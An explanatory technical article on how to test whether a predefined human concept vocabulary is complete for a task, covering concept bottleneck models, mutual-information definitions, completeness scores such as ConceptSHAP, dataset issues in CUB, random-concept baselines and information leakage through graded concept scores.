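# Testing whether a task fits inside a predefined human concept vocabulary

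## What it means for a task to fit a vocabulary

People often oversee an AI system through a *concept vocabulary*, a fixed list of concepts. Each concept is a property of an input that people can name and recognise, such as "has a hooked beak" for a bird or "bone spur" for a knee X-ray. A developer draws up the list in advance, the system computes a value for each concept, and a person reads those values to check or correct the system's answer. If the answer depends on something the list leaves out, the person can read every value correctly and still not know where the answer came from. Researchers can define exactly when a vocabulary is rich enough for a task, but testing whether a given vocabulary meets that definition is harder.

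A classifier might identify birds from short video clips with sound, using a vocabulary that contains only body features such as beak shape, wing colour and size. It does well until it has to distinguish alder flycatchers from willow flycatchers, two small North American birds that look almost the same and that birders tell apart by song. The clip contains the song, but the vocabulary has no concept for it, so even perfectly accurate concept values are the same for both birds, and anyone who sees only those values has to guess. Song is a *missing concept*, meaning a property that matters to the task but is neither in the vocabulary nor expressible as a combination of its concepts.

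If the clips are muted, the guess gets no better, but the vocabulary is no longer the cause, because nothing in a silent clip separates the birds either. A good definition of fit has to treat the muted clips differently from the ones with sound.

### Concept bottleneck models and interventions

The question arises most clearly for the *concept bottleneck model*, a design that *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived from older work on recognising faces and animals. The model has two stages. An encoder g takes the input x and computes one *concept score* per concept. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives a general account in which each score approximates the probability that the concept is present in x. A predictor f then computes the answer from the scores alone, so the whole model is f(g(x)). In Koh and colleagues'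 knee X-ray version, g scores ten clinical findings and f uses them to grade the severity of arthritis.

Since the answer depends only on the scores, a person can change it by changing a score. In a *concept intervention*, the person replaces the model's values for some concepts with the true values, leaves the other scores alone and runs f again. Koh and colleagues simulated this with radiologists' recorded readings. Correcting two of the ten findings cut the model's typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a severity scale from 0 to 3.

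The operation changes a number inside the model, not the patient's knee. It is not always a plain substitution, because some predictors read unbounded scores instead of probabilities, and no single score means "present". For their bird models, Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the score's training values for "present" and the 5th for "absent", a workaround they call ad hoc.

An intervention can only supply values for concepts on the list. A birder can correct any number of body features but cannot give the model the bird's song, because song is not on the list.

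### The exact condition

The condition for fit uses two quantities from information theory. Write Y for the true answer, X for the input and C for the true values of all the concepts in the vocabulary. The *entropy* of Y measures how uncertain the answer is, in bits:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

It is 0 when the answer is certain and 1 bit for a fair coin toss. H(Y|C) is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the concept values. *Mutual information* is the drop in uncertainty that some piece of knowledge brings, so I(Y;X) = H(Y) − H(Y|X). The version that matters here starts from a person who already knows the concepts and asks what the full input would add:

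I(Y;X|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|X,C)

A vocabulary is *complete* for a task when I(Y;X|C) = 0, meaning that once the concept values are known, the input carries no further information about the answer. Espinosa Zarlenga writes "≈ 0", which is more realistic. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 works on these models, describes the same condition as an assumption built into their design. The flycatcher clips satisfy this condition only when the sound is off.

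Some recent work asks for more. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, call a concept set incomplete whenever H(Y|C) > 0, so a complete one has to settle the answer with no uncertainty at all. Rearranging the formula above shows what the extra demand amounts to:

H(Y|C) = I(Y;X|C) + H(Y|X,C)

The last term is the uncertainty that remains even when the entire input and the concepts are known. It might come from annotation errors or a muted microphone. Adding more concepts derived from the input cannot remove it, yet the strict definition treats it as a shortcoming of the vocabulary.

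Suppose two bird species, A and B, are equally common. The vocabulary has one concept, "has a hooked beak", and the rest of the input is a song, either buzzy or clear. In the first case, "chance labels", the beak determines the species, but the labeller recorded the wrong species one time in ten. In the second case, "song labels", the song determines the species and every label is correct.

| Hooked beak | Song | Share of clips | Probability of label A (chance labels) | Probability of label A (song labels) |
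|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Buzzy | 45% | 0.9 | 1 |
| Yes | Clear | 5% | 0.9 | 0 |
| No | Buzzy | 5% | 0.1 | 1 |
| No | Clear | 45% | 0.1 | 0 |

With either kind of label, 90% of the hook-beaked birds carry label A, and so do 10% of the others. H(Y|C) is therefore −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits, in both cases, and the vocabulary fails the strict definition. With chance labels, the probability of label A stays at 0.9 or 0.1 whatever the bird sings, so I(Y;X|C) = 0 and the vocabulary is complete. With song labels, hearing the song removes the remaining uncertainty, so I(Y;X|C) is the full 0.47 bits, and only then would a new concept help.

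Someone who had only the true concept values and labels, without the clips, could not tell these two situations apart, because the data would be the same in both. A test for missing concepts therefore has to use the input as well, typically by training an unrestricted model on it and comparing that model with one restricted to the concepts.

Some papers treat the two definitions as equivalent. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) equates "the concepts do not fully determine the answer" with "the input adds something to the concepts", but the chance labels are a counterexample. The definitions do agree when the input determines the answer, since H(Y|X,C) is then zero, but real labels rarely meet this condition. Verghese and colleagues assume it holds by making the answer a function of listed and unlisted concepts, both of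 which an ideal encoder could read from the input. Espinosa Zarlenga also co-authored that paper, so the change of definition seems to reflect convenience more than disagreement.

### Covering the task and covering the model

So far, Y has meant the true answer. If Y is instead the model's own output, the same formula tests whether the vocabulary covers what the model computes, whether or not the model is right. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026) call this *model completeness* in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*. They measure its failure as the smallest average gap that any predictor using only the concept representations could achieve between its predictions and the model's outputs. For an ordinary network, the strict and looser definitions are equivalent because the same input always gives the same output.

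A vocabulary can cover a task without covering what a model uses to perform it. Koh and colleagues cut birds out of their photographs and pasted each species onto its own kind of background, such as a forest path. At test time they shuffled the backgrounds. A standard network without a bottleneck misclassified 63% of the test birds, compared with 48 to 50% for the bottleneck models. Body features still described the species as well as before, but they did not describe the scenery that the standard network had come to rely on.

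The vocabulary can also cover the model but not the task. An overseer can fully understand a network that uses only the listed body features and ignores sound, but that network will be very poor at identifying flycatchers.

Task coverage matters to a developer who wants to know whether the job can be done in these terms at all, while model coverage matters to an overseer who wants to know whether the concept values account for what the system is doing. A good result on the task is no evidence of model coverage. The bottleneck design guarantees that the answer depends on the concept *scores*, but this doesn't establish model coverage either, because a score is a number with many decimal places and can carry task information beyond the concept's true value. This problem is known as leakage. The *completeness score* is the share of a model's above-chance accuracy that its concept scores can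 recover. It combines elements of both kinds of coverage, since it counts correct answers to the task but measures them against the model's own accuracy.

### Four ways to do badly

A bottleneck model may have poor accuracy because it lacks a concept the task requires, or it may have every concept it needs and fail for some other reason. These causes call for different remedies, but they are hard to separate on real data because nobody knows the true rule. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Measuring What Matters* by inventing tasks and writing the rules themselves. In one task, a model sorts pictures of fictional robots into "Glorps" and "Drents" by their body parts. In the other, it decides whether a completed Sudoku board is valid.

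A vocabulary can lack a concept that the task needs. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example. A model recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts that pathologists routinely record, such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which no concept describing the local tissue expresses.

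**A concept the detectors miss.** The robot rule depends on knees, and "has knees" is on the list, but the trained detectors recognise knees no better than chance. Small errors can do as much damage when there are many concepts. The Sudoku vocabulary has 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block, and a board is valid exactly when all 27 hold, so the vocabulary is complete even in the strict sense. Yet if each detector errs independently at rate ε, the model mislabels a valid board with probability 1 − (1 − ε)²⁷. With a 1% error rate per concept, it mislabels about 24% of valid boards.

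A predictor can lose accuracy because concepts are missing or because it combines them with the wrong rule, and the size of the drop doesn't show which is the cause. Parisini and colleagues trained predictors directly on true concept values, so errors in detecting concepts couldn't affect the results. On a dataset of simple drawn shapes, removing some concepts lowered accuracy from 100% to 75%, while keeping all the concepts but forcing a linear rule onto a non-linear task lowered it to 81%. On a small artificial table of data, the order was reversed, with 79% accuracy for the missing concepts and 69% for the wrong rule.

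They advise training several predictors on the true concept values, starting with a linear one and adding flexibility. If a flexible predictor recovers the accuracy, the rule was at fault. If none does, they conclude that the concept set is incomplete. However, the procedure cannot be used to distinguish a missing concept from noisy labels, because it uses only concept values and labels, like the spreadsheet in the bird example.

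**Concepts can be too fine or too coarse.** The robots' feet come in ten shapes, five pointy and five flat, and only whether they are pointy or flat matters to the rule. Skirzyński and colleagues imagined annotators who see a training sample with six of the ten shapes and list those six as separate concepts. In the test set, 40% of the robots have feet that match none of the six, so every foot concept is false for them and nothing records whether their feet are pointy. Even when given the correct value for every concept, the model classified only 77% of these robots correctly, compared with 92% of the rest. A concept can also be too coarse. For example, "has patterned wings" doesn't distinguish a species with striped wings from one with spotted wings.

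I(Y;X|C) is an average over a population of inputs, so whether a vocabulary is complete for a task depends on the population, and a result for one population may not hold for another. In the foot example, the six concepts cover every foot in the training sample and fall short only when new robots are added.

A test of a vocabulary is only as useful as its power to tell these causes apart. Plain task accuracy separates none of them.

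### CUB and AwA2

Most of the evidence on vocabularies comes from a few datasets. Among 123 papers on concept bottleneck models since 2020, Skirzyński and colleagues found 72 that use CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds) and 22 that use AwA2 (Animals with Attributes 2). CUB has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Its original annotations cover 312 attributes, recorded for each photograph by a single crowdworker rather than a birding expert. AwA2 has 37,322 images of animals and 85 concepts, such as "stripes".

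Almost nobody uses those 312 attributes unchanged. Koh and colleagues found them noisy, so they took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, for example, every crow is labeled as having black wings. They then kept only the attributes that at least ten species share, which left the 112 concepts now in common use.

As Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, the vote gives each species a unique string of concept values, identical for every photograph of that species. The true concept values therefore determine the species, so the 112-concept vocabulary is complete by construction, under either definition, whatever the photographs show. The per-species values agree with the crowdworkers' per-image records on only about 82% of image–concept pairs, and on about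 84% when the crowdworker was most certain. Some of the disagreement comes from parts that are out of view, males and females that look different, and mistakes.

When Saralajew and colleagues trained predictors on the per-image concept values instead, the best one named the right species only 37.5% of the time, while common bottleneck models have reported accuracies above 70%. They do not treat 37.5% as a ceiling, since one crowdworker's yes-or-no labels lose detail that a photograph retains. Still, the same 112 concepts count as a perfect fit with per-species labels and look like a poor fit with per-image labels. Researchers delete concepts when they want a CUB vocabulary that is incomplete even with per-species labels. Espinosa Zarlenga, for instance, keeps 22 of the 112.

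## Completeness scores

*On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) defines a completeness score that compares the accuracy of a model restricted to the concepts with that of an unrestricted model. The score is 1 when the concepts are enough to match the unrestricted model's accuracy and 0 when they are no better than guessing. *ConSim* (2025), a framework for evaluating concept-based explanations, uses the same formula.

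### How the score works

The method applies to any trained neural network, with or without a bottleneck. Here f is the whole network, not just the final predictor as in the bottleneck notation above. The developer splits f into two parts at an inner layer. The first part, Φ, turns the input x into a long list of numbers, the layer's *activations*. The second part, h, turns the activations into a probability for each class, so f(x) = h(Φ(x)).

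Each concept is a direction in the space of activations. With a predefined vocabulary, a developer can find the direction for "has a hooked beak" by training a linear classifier to separate the activations of hook-beaked birds from those of other birds. Yeh and colleagues instead wrote an algorithm that searches for useful directions and leaves people to name them afterwards. The score works the same way for both. It takes four steps:

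1. Compute the concept scores v(x). Each one measures how closely the activations line up with the concept's direction, and values below a threshold become zero. Every patch of an image, or phrase of a text, gets its own set of scores.
2. Train a map g from the concept scores back to the inner layer, so that its output can stand in for the real activations.
3. Run the rest of the network, h, on this stand-in without changing h, and take the most probable class.
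4. Compare the resulting accuracy with that of the original network.

As a formula, the completeness score η is

η = (A_concepts − a_r) / (A_model − a_r)

A_concepts = sup_g P[y = argmax_k h_k(g(v(x)))]

A_model = P[y = argmax_k f_k(x)]

Here y is the correct label, k runs over the classes, and h_k and f_k are the probabilities for class k. sup_g means the best accuracy any map g could reach, and a_r is the accuracy of random guessing. Suppose there are ten equally common classes, and accuracy is 90% for the model, 74% using the concepts alone, and 10% for random guessing. The completeness score is then (0.74 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.80.

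Yeh and colleagues kept h instead of training a new classifier straight from the concept scores to the answer, which would have been simpler. They did so because they wanted the result to depend on the network under study, and because training g alone takes much less compute. In their experiments, g is a two-layer network with 500 hidden units.

The denominator uses the model's accuracy, so the score can distinguish the two cases in the table of hooked beaks and songs above, but only if the model is good. With chance labels, no model can do better than 90%. A good model that uses both beak and song gets 90%, and the beak alone also gets 90%, so the score is 1. With song labels, the good model gets 100% and the beak alone still gets 90%, so the score is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. But a model that ignores the song also gets 90% with song labels, and the score is then 1 even though the vocabulary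 doesn't cover the task.

For the same reason, scoring a bottleneck model against itself is pointless, since the result is 1 by construction. Yeh and colleagues also describe a version without a model, which replaces the model's output with the true labels. The denominator becomes 1 − a_r, and label noise counts against the vocabulary, as it does under the strict definition of completeness. Both cases in the bird table would score 0.8.

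### Subtracting chance

Some completeness scores don't subtract a_r. In *GCExplainer*, Magister, Kazhdan and colleagues (2021) studied graph neural networks, which classify things made of linked parts, such as molecules. They grouped similar activations into clusters, treated each cluster as a concept, and trained a decision tree to predict the label from the clusters. They used the tree's plain accuracy as the completeness score.

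On a dataset of molecules classified by whether they cause mutations in bacteria, the completeness score was 0.713 and the network's own accuracy was 0.869. Guessing between the two classes gives 0.5, so the normalised score is (0.713 − 0.5) / (0.869 − 0.5), or about 0.58. The unadjusted ratio is higher, at 82%, because it includes the accuracy that guessing would achieve. Magister and colleagues take 0.713 to mean that the concepts describe 71.3% of the dataset, but by that standard random guessing would describe half of it.

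On a dataset of Reddit discussions, also with two classes, the tree scored 0.967 and the network 0.899, which gives a completeness score of 1.17 after normalisation. The score can exceed 1 because a predictor trained on the correct labels can correct some of the model's errors.

Random guessing is also too low a baseline when one class dominates. If 90% of inputs belong to one of two classes and the model is right 95% of the time, a map g that ignores the concepts and always produces the common class scores (0.90 − 0.50) / (0.95 − 0.50), or 0.89. Setting a_r to the accuracy of always guessing the most common class removes this problem.

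### The XOR example and ConceptSHAP

A vocabulary with 19 of the 20 concepts that a model uses can score no better than an empty one, so a completeness score of 0.8 does not mean that the vocabulary contains 80% of the concepts it needs. Yeh and colleagues show this with a model that takes m yes-or-no features, each present half the time and independent of the rest, and computes their XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 when an odd number of features are present. If the vocabulary contains all m features, they determine the answer and the score is 1. If any one is missing, the score is 0, because the missing feature is as likely to flip the answer as not, whatever the values of the others.

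The example also shows why a concept's importance depends on which others are in the vocabulary. With three features, adding the third to an empty vocabulary, or to one that contains only the first, doesn't change the score. Adding it to a vocabulary that contains the first two raises the score from 0 to 1. If a vocabulary contains duplicates, such as "hooked beak" and "curved beak" for the same property, removing either one doesn't change the score, so a developer who tests them one at a time might discard both.

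Yeh and colleagues' answer is *ConceptSHAP*, which applies the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing out what a group has earned together. The importance of concept i is

s_i = Σ_S [(m − |S| − 1)! |S|! / m!] × [η(S ∪ {i}) − η(S)]

where S runs over every set of the other concepts and |S| is the number of concepts in it. In effect, the rule adds the concepts in every possible order, notes how much the score rises when concept i joins, and averages the rises. In the XOR example each concept comes last in one order out of m, so each gets 1/m. Two duplicates share their joint contribution equally.

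The Shapley value is the only rule for assigning importance to concepts that satisfies four conditions. The importances add up to the total completeness score. Interchangeable concepts get equal importance. A concept that never changes the score gets zero importance. If a completeness score is a weighted sum of two others, its importances are the same weighted sum of theirs. Yeh and colleagues also compute importance for one class at a time, by restricting the test to inputs from that class.

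Exact calculation is rarely feasible because even 53 concepts have about nine quadrillion subsets, so the values are estimated by regression on a sample of subsets. A more serious limitation for a predefined vocabulary is that ConceptSHAP only divides the score that the listed concepts achieve together. If the XOR vocabulary lacks one feature, every subset scores 0, so every remaining concept does too, even though the model uses them all. A low ConceptSHAP value is weak evidence that a model ignores a concept unless the vocabulary as a whole scores well.

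### Shapes, animals and film reviews

Yeh and colleagues first tried their method on artificial images for which they knew the right concepts. Each image contained up to 15 kinds of shape, but only five affected the labels, through rules such as "the second shape or the third, but not both". They then showed 20 people the image patches closest to each discovered concept and asked which shape the patches had in common. People identified all five relevant shapes from their algorithm's patches, and an average of 3.9 from those of the best other method, principal component analysis.

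The second test used a classifier that recognises 50 kinds of animal with 90% accuracy. The algorithm produced 70 concepts, or 53 after near-duplicates were removed, and completeness stayed above 0.9 over a wide range of settings. High scores are expected because the algorithm chooses its directions partly to maximise completeness. A list that people wrote beforehand doesn't have this advantage. One of the discovered concepts was grass, which mattered for identifying squirrels, rabbits and bobcats, so this model also relied on scenery.

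For a model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, also with 90% accuracy, four concepts scored 0.97. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so this score corresponds to an accuracy of about 88.8%. The four ConceptSHAP values should add up to 0.97, but the published values (0.280, 0.306, 0.174 and 0.141) add up to 0.901, perhaps because they are estimates. Yeh and colleagues also checked that the concepts affect the model's output. Adding five phrases typical of the most negative concept to each review lowered the average output from 0.52 to 0.10, while adding phrases typical of the most positive concept raised it to 0.68.

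The phrases for the negative concepts include "poorly constructed" and "too dumb", and one of the positive concepts includes words like "excellent" and "wonderful". These nearly restate the sentiment label. The completeness score doesn't penalize this, so a vocabulary with the single concept "this review is positive" could score 1 even though an overseer would learn nothing from it about how the model reached its prediction.

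### Matching the labels or matching the model

Both accuracies in the formula measure agreement with the correct labels, so a perfect score doesn't mean the concepts reproduce the model's answers. If the model and the concept-based predictor are each right on 90% of inputs but err on entirely different ones, they disagree on 20% of inputs. The score is still 1, even though this disagreement is a failure of model coverage.

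The remedy is to replace the correct labels with the model's own answers. Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*, do this, and they show that in the simplest case nobody has to train g. Suppose that the model gives one of two answers, f(x) = +1 or −1, and that the vocabulary has a single concept, c(x) = +1 if present and −1 if absent. The best accuracy that the concept allows is then

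A_concepts = ½ + ½ Σ_ℓ |E[f(x) | c(x) = ℓ]| × P(c(x) = ℓ)

where ℓ takes the values +1 and −1, and E[f(x) | c(x) = ℓ] is the model's average answer over inputs with that concept value.

However complicated g is, it has only two possible inputs, "present" and "absent", so it can lead to only one answer for each. The best answer is the one the model outputs more often for the group of examples with that input. If the model outputs +1 for a share p of the group, its average output is 2p − 1, and the more common output covers a share ½ + ½|2p − 1|. Weighting the two groups by size gives the formula, which requires only counting to calculate.

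Suppose a model assigns 90% of hook-beaked birds and 10% of other birds to species A, and the two groups are equally large. If species A is coded as 1 and any other answer as −1, the model's average answers for the two groups are 0.8 and −0.8. The best accuracy in predicting its answers from beak shape is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. The model's accuracy against its own answers is 1, so the completeness score is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8.

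Feng and colleagues prove the formula for one concept. The same counting argument extends to several concepts by taking the model's most common answer for each combination of concept values, but the combinations soon outnumber the data. The 27 yes-or-no concepts in the Sudoku vocabulary allow up to 134 million combinations. Scoring a vocabulary that large requires training a predictor that can generalise to combinations not in the data.

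The formula also needs a concept label for every input. Feng and colleagues labeled 64 concepts by asking an image-captioning model 11 differently worded questions about each. When they counted a concept as present only if more than five answers were yes, the labels matched human labels 81% of the time and included 77% of the concepts that were present. Such errors usually make a vocabulary look less complete than it is.

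For their measure of model completeness, Kůr and colleagues show that the completeness error is at most L × R. R is the average error when a decoder rebuilds the inner layer from the concept representations, and L limits how much the rest of the network can magnify a change in that layer. Perfect reconstruction therefore guarantees completeness, but poor reconstruction doesn't rule it out, because the model may never use the lost information. The bound is weak when L is large, and Yeh and colleagues warn that later layers can turn a small difference into a large one.

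### Problems with the trained map

The definition refers to the best possible g, but in practice a developer gets whatever g the training run produces. If training goes badly, a good vocabulary gets a poor score. *Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts* (2023) gives an example, using concepts discovered inside a language model that sorts news stories into four topics. Recovered accuracy improved as the number of concepts rose to 10, but training failed completely with 50 or 100. Extra concepts cannot lower the best achievable accuracy, since g can leave them unused, so the problem was in the training. One precaution is to train the same kind of map on the layer's full activations. If even that map can't recover the model's accuracy, the score for the concepts means little.

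Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, tested a trained map on a case where they knew the answer in advance. They took a classifier for 101 kinds of object and used the 101 directions by which its final layer scores the classes as the "concepts". No other set of directions could describe that layer better, yet predictions made through the trained map matched the model's on only 9.0% of images. With random directions, they matched on 97.6%. With a different training objective, agreement was about 6% for both sets of directions.

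This is weaker evidence against the original score than it appears, because Kumar and Ahuja's map used a single concept for each class, whereas Yeh and colleagues' g takes all the scores together. With all 101 scores, a linear map could in principle reproduce the classifier. Still, the experiment shows that a trained map can rank meaningless directions far above the model's own directions.

Kumar and Ahuja propose a replacement, SURF (Surrogate Faithfulness), that needs no training. It multiplies each concept score by the concept's stated importance, sums the products for each class, and compares the sums with the model's outputs for all classes. On the same test, it gave 100% agreement for the model's own directions and 1.3% for random ones. Kumar and Ahuja also found that comparing only the top class can mislead. When they kept the right directions but randomized the importances, the top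 class still matched 97.5% of the time, although the two sets of probabilities were 0.86 apart on a scale from 0 to 1.

Their main objection to g is its complexity. They treat g as a stand-in for the reasoning a person must do to get from the concepts to the answer, and nobody can do a calculation with a million learned parameters in their head. That objection seems right for an overseer who wants to follow the model's reasoning, but a flexible g is better for testing whether the vocabulary lacks anything. A weighted sum cannot compute XOR, so when the answer depends on the XOR of two concepts, a linear test would give too low a score to a vocabulary that contains every concept the model uses.

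*CBM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for concept bottleneck models, also drops the map. It ranks a model's concepts by how much masking each one changes the score for the correct class. It then adds or removes the concepts one at a time and tracks accuracy. A model does well if accuracy rises quickly as concepts are added and falls quickly as they are removed. This rewards a vocabulary in which a few concepts account for most of the accuracy, which is different from having no gaps. A complete XOR vocabulary would do badly on the addition test, because accuracy would stay at chance until the last concept was added. Kumar and Ahuja distrust deletion tests in general, since setting a concept to zero may not remove it cleanly and can put the model in a state that no real input produces.

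### Random concepts

A high completeness score means little unless a meaningless vocabulary of the same size would score much lower, which is often not the case. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) examined models that add a concept layer to an already trained network. When the concepts were random directions, accuracy approached that of the unrestricted classifier as the number of concepts grew. Learned concepts did only marginally better than the same number of random ones.

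Simple algebra explains much of this. If a layer has 512 activations, 512 random directions almost certainly give 512 independent equations, which are enough to work out every activation exactly. A list of 512 meaningless concepts would therefore be fully complete for that layer. Using fewer directions loses some information, but a classifier rarely needs all the information in the layer.

*Concept Flow Models* (2026) reports accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Two standard concept models reached 90.9% and 91.2% with meaningful concepts, and a model with random concepts reached 89.2%. After subtracting the 10% expected from guessing, the accuracy with random concepts is about 98% of the accuracy with meaningful ones. The paper therefore reports the gain over random concepts alongside accuracy. It also proposes a model that makes decisions in a hierarchy, using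 a small set of concepts at each step. That model reached 91.6% with meaningful concepts and only 76.5% with random ones, so its accuracy is better evidence that the concepts matter.

The completeness score could use the same baseline. In the earlier example, the concepts give 74% accuracy and the model gives 90%. If an equal number of random directions gives 70%, replacing a_r with 70% lowers the score from 0.80 to 0.20.

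A model can classify images correctly even when its concept names are nonsense. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) replaced the concept names in a bird classifier with phrases such as "bird pizza", had an automatic annotator look for them in the training images, and trained the model as usual. The model could still pick the correct class from one or two of these concepts. The annotator had looked for each phrase only in images of the classes assigned to it, so a "bird pizza" label revealed the class. This is a form of leakage, and it raises the vocabulary's completeness score.

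### Complete but hard to understand

Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, compute completeness from the model's weights, without labels or a trained map. They work at the last layer, where the network scores a class by multiplying each activation by a weight and adding up the results. In their method a concept can span many directions at once. They split the list of weights w into a part that lies within the concepts and a remainder w⊥ at right angles to all of them. The score for the class is

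η = 1 − |w⊥|² / |w|²

If the weights are (3, 4) and the concepts cover only the first of the two activations, the score is 1 − 16/25 = 0.36. The score doesn't depend on how activations behave on real inputs, so a large weight outside the concepts lowers it even if the activation it multiplies rarely changes.

Vielhaben and colleagues needed an average of 4.8 concepts per class to reach a completeness score of 0.5 on an image classifier, compared with 146.7 when each concept had to be a single direction. But their concepts span 44 directions each on average, so 4.8 of them cover about 210 directions, more than the 146.7 covered by the single-direction concepts.

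Completeness scores can differ between two copies of the same network architecture that were trained differently. For the class "beach wagon", five concepts scored 0.89 on one copy and 0.49 on the other, which was more accurate across the ten classes in the study. A developer who retrains a model therefore has to measure completeness again, even if the task and the architecture stay the same.

Completeness scores don't measure whether people can tell what the concepts are. Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues tested this with 41 people in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*. Each question showed an image with one region highlighted, along with five concepts illustrated by example images, and participants chose the concept the region belonged to. With MCD's concepts, they were right 31% of the time, not far above the 20% expected from guessing.

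Grobrügge and colleagues then changed how the method finds concepts, using a segmentation model to cut images into whole objects and parts before grouping the pieces. They kept the weight-based calculation of completeness. With the revised concepts, people chose correctly 70% of the time. The original concepts had failed mainly because they resembled one another. Participants called 50% of them recognisable, but only 38% were both recognisable and described differently from the other concepts in the same question. For the revised concepts, the figures were 67% and 61%.

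## Leakage: when a concept score says more than the concept

A bottleneck model can beat chance on a task even when its vocabulary is useless for it. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained a model to tell whether a handwritten digit is odd or even using two concepts, "is a 3" and "is a 4". They removed every 3 and 4 from both the training and the test images. Both concepts were therefore false for every remaining image, so a predictor given only their true values would be right half the time, by chance. The model was right 67.3% of the time, but its accuracy dropped to 50.5% when the researchers rounded each concept score to yes or no.

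The idea for the experiment came from *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021), which used the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5" and got 69% accuracy. The extra accuracy comes from leakage, meaning that the concept scores carry information that the true concept values don't.

### How a graded score carries more than its concept

An encoder trained on no images of 4s learns to classify every image as "not a 4", but its numerical score still varies with the image's distance from the boundary it has learned between 4s and everything else. Some digits lie closer to that boundary than others, so the score contains information about which digit the image shows. The predictor can use this information as long as the small differences in score follow a pattern.

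To explain the pattern, Mahinpei and colleagues computed the first principal component of the images, the direction along which the images vary most. This component alone predicts whether a digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy, and the "is a 4" score correlates strongly with it (−0.72).

Researchers had previously blamed leakage on *joint training*, in which the encoder and the predictor learn together and the encoder is rewarded for anything that improves the final answer. Mahinpei and colleagues trained the encoder first, without any odd-or-even labels, and the scores still leaked. Joint training can still make leakage worse. In another of their experiments, the answer was "yes" when at least two of three independent concepts were present, each present half the time. With only two concepts in the vocabulary, the true values determine the answer when they agree and leave a 50% chance of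 guessing it when they don't, so the best possible accuracy is 75%. A jointly trained bottleneck model with the same two concepts got more than 90%, because both of its scores had absorbed information about the missing third concept.

Leakage also inflates completeness scores. Mahinpei and colleagues built a small artificial task with three concepts, where guessing is right about 60% of the time and an unrestricted network is right 99.3%. A predictor given the true concept values got 74.5%, which is a completeness score of about 0.37. A predictor given the encoder's scores instead got 95.9%, which raised completeness to 0.91. Squeezing those scores into the range from 0 to 1 lowered accuracy to 89.5% and completeness to 0.75. The vocabulary was the same each time, so most of the measured completeness came from how the model represented its concepts.

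### Leakage in bits

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage with the same quantities that define completeness. Write Ĉ for the model's concept scores and C, as before, for the true values:

I(Y;Ĉ|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|Ĉ,C)

Leakage is how much the concept scores reduce uncertainty about the answer for someone who already knows the true concept values. It is zero if the scores add nothing.

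The bird example with song labels shows how this works. The only concept is "has a hooked beak", but the song determines the species. Suppose the encoder produces these scores:

| Hooked beak | Song | Share of clips | Species | Beak score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Buzzy | 45% | A | 0.98 |
| Yes | Clear | 5% | B | 0.91 |
| No | Buzzy | 5% | A | 0.09 |
| No | Clear | 45% | B | 0.02 |

Every beak score is on the correct side of 0.5, so an overseer who checks them will find nothing wrong. But the second decimal place encodes the song. H(Y|C) is 0.47 bits, as calculated earlier, and H(Y|Ĉ,C) is zero, so the leakage is 0.47 bits and the model is always right. Rounding the scores lowers the leakage to zero and the accuracy to 90%.

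Leakage is usually partial. Suppose only half of the birds in the two middle rows get the scores shown there, and the rest get the usual 0.98 or 0.02 for their beak shape. Then H(Y|Ĉ,C) is 0.28 bits and the leakage is 0.19 bits.

The definition has a useful consequence for testing a vocabulary. The encoder computes Ĉ from the input X, so the scores can't contain more about the answer than the input does:

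I(Y;Ĉ|C) ≤ I(Y;X|C)

The right-hand side is zero when the vocabulary is complete, so any leakage in this sense proves that the vocabulary is missing something. Finding no leakage doesn't prove that the vocabulary is complete, because an incomplete vocabulary with rounded scores may leak nothing. Makonnen and colleagues suggest dividing the left side by the right to get the share of the missing information that gets through the scores.

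### What rounding removes and what it costs

Rounded scores can differ from the true values only where the encoder makes a mistake, so only the mistakes can leak extra information. If an encoder gets a concept wrong 5% of the time, its rounded value can carry at most 0.29 bits beyond the true one. At that error rate, 112 concepts could in principle carry 32 extra bits, and identifying one of 200 bird species takes fewer than 8.

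Rounding also doesn't make a meaningless vocabulary meaningful. Mahinpei and colleagues defined each concept by randomly splitting the space of digit images in two, then used these concepts to classify the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7 as odd or even. With 100 such concepts, graded scores gave 92.4% accuracy and yes-or-no values still gave 78.3%. By the formula above, the information in the yes-or-no values doesn't count as leakage as long as they are the concepts' true values, even though the concepts mean nothing to a person.

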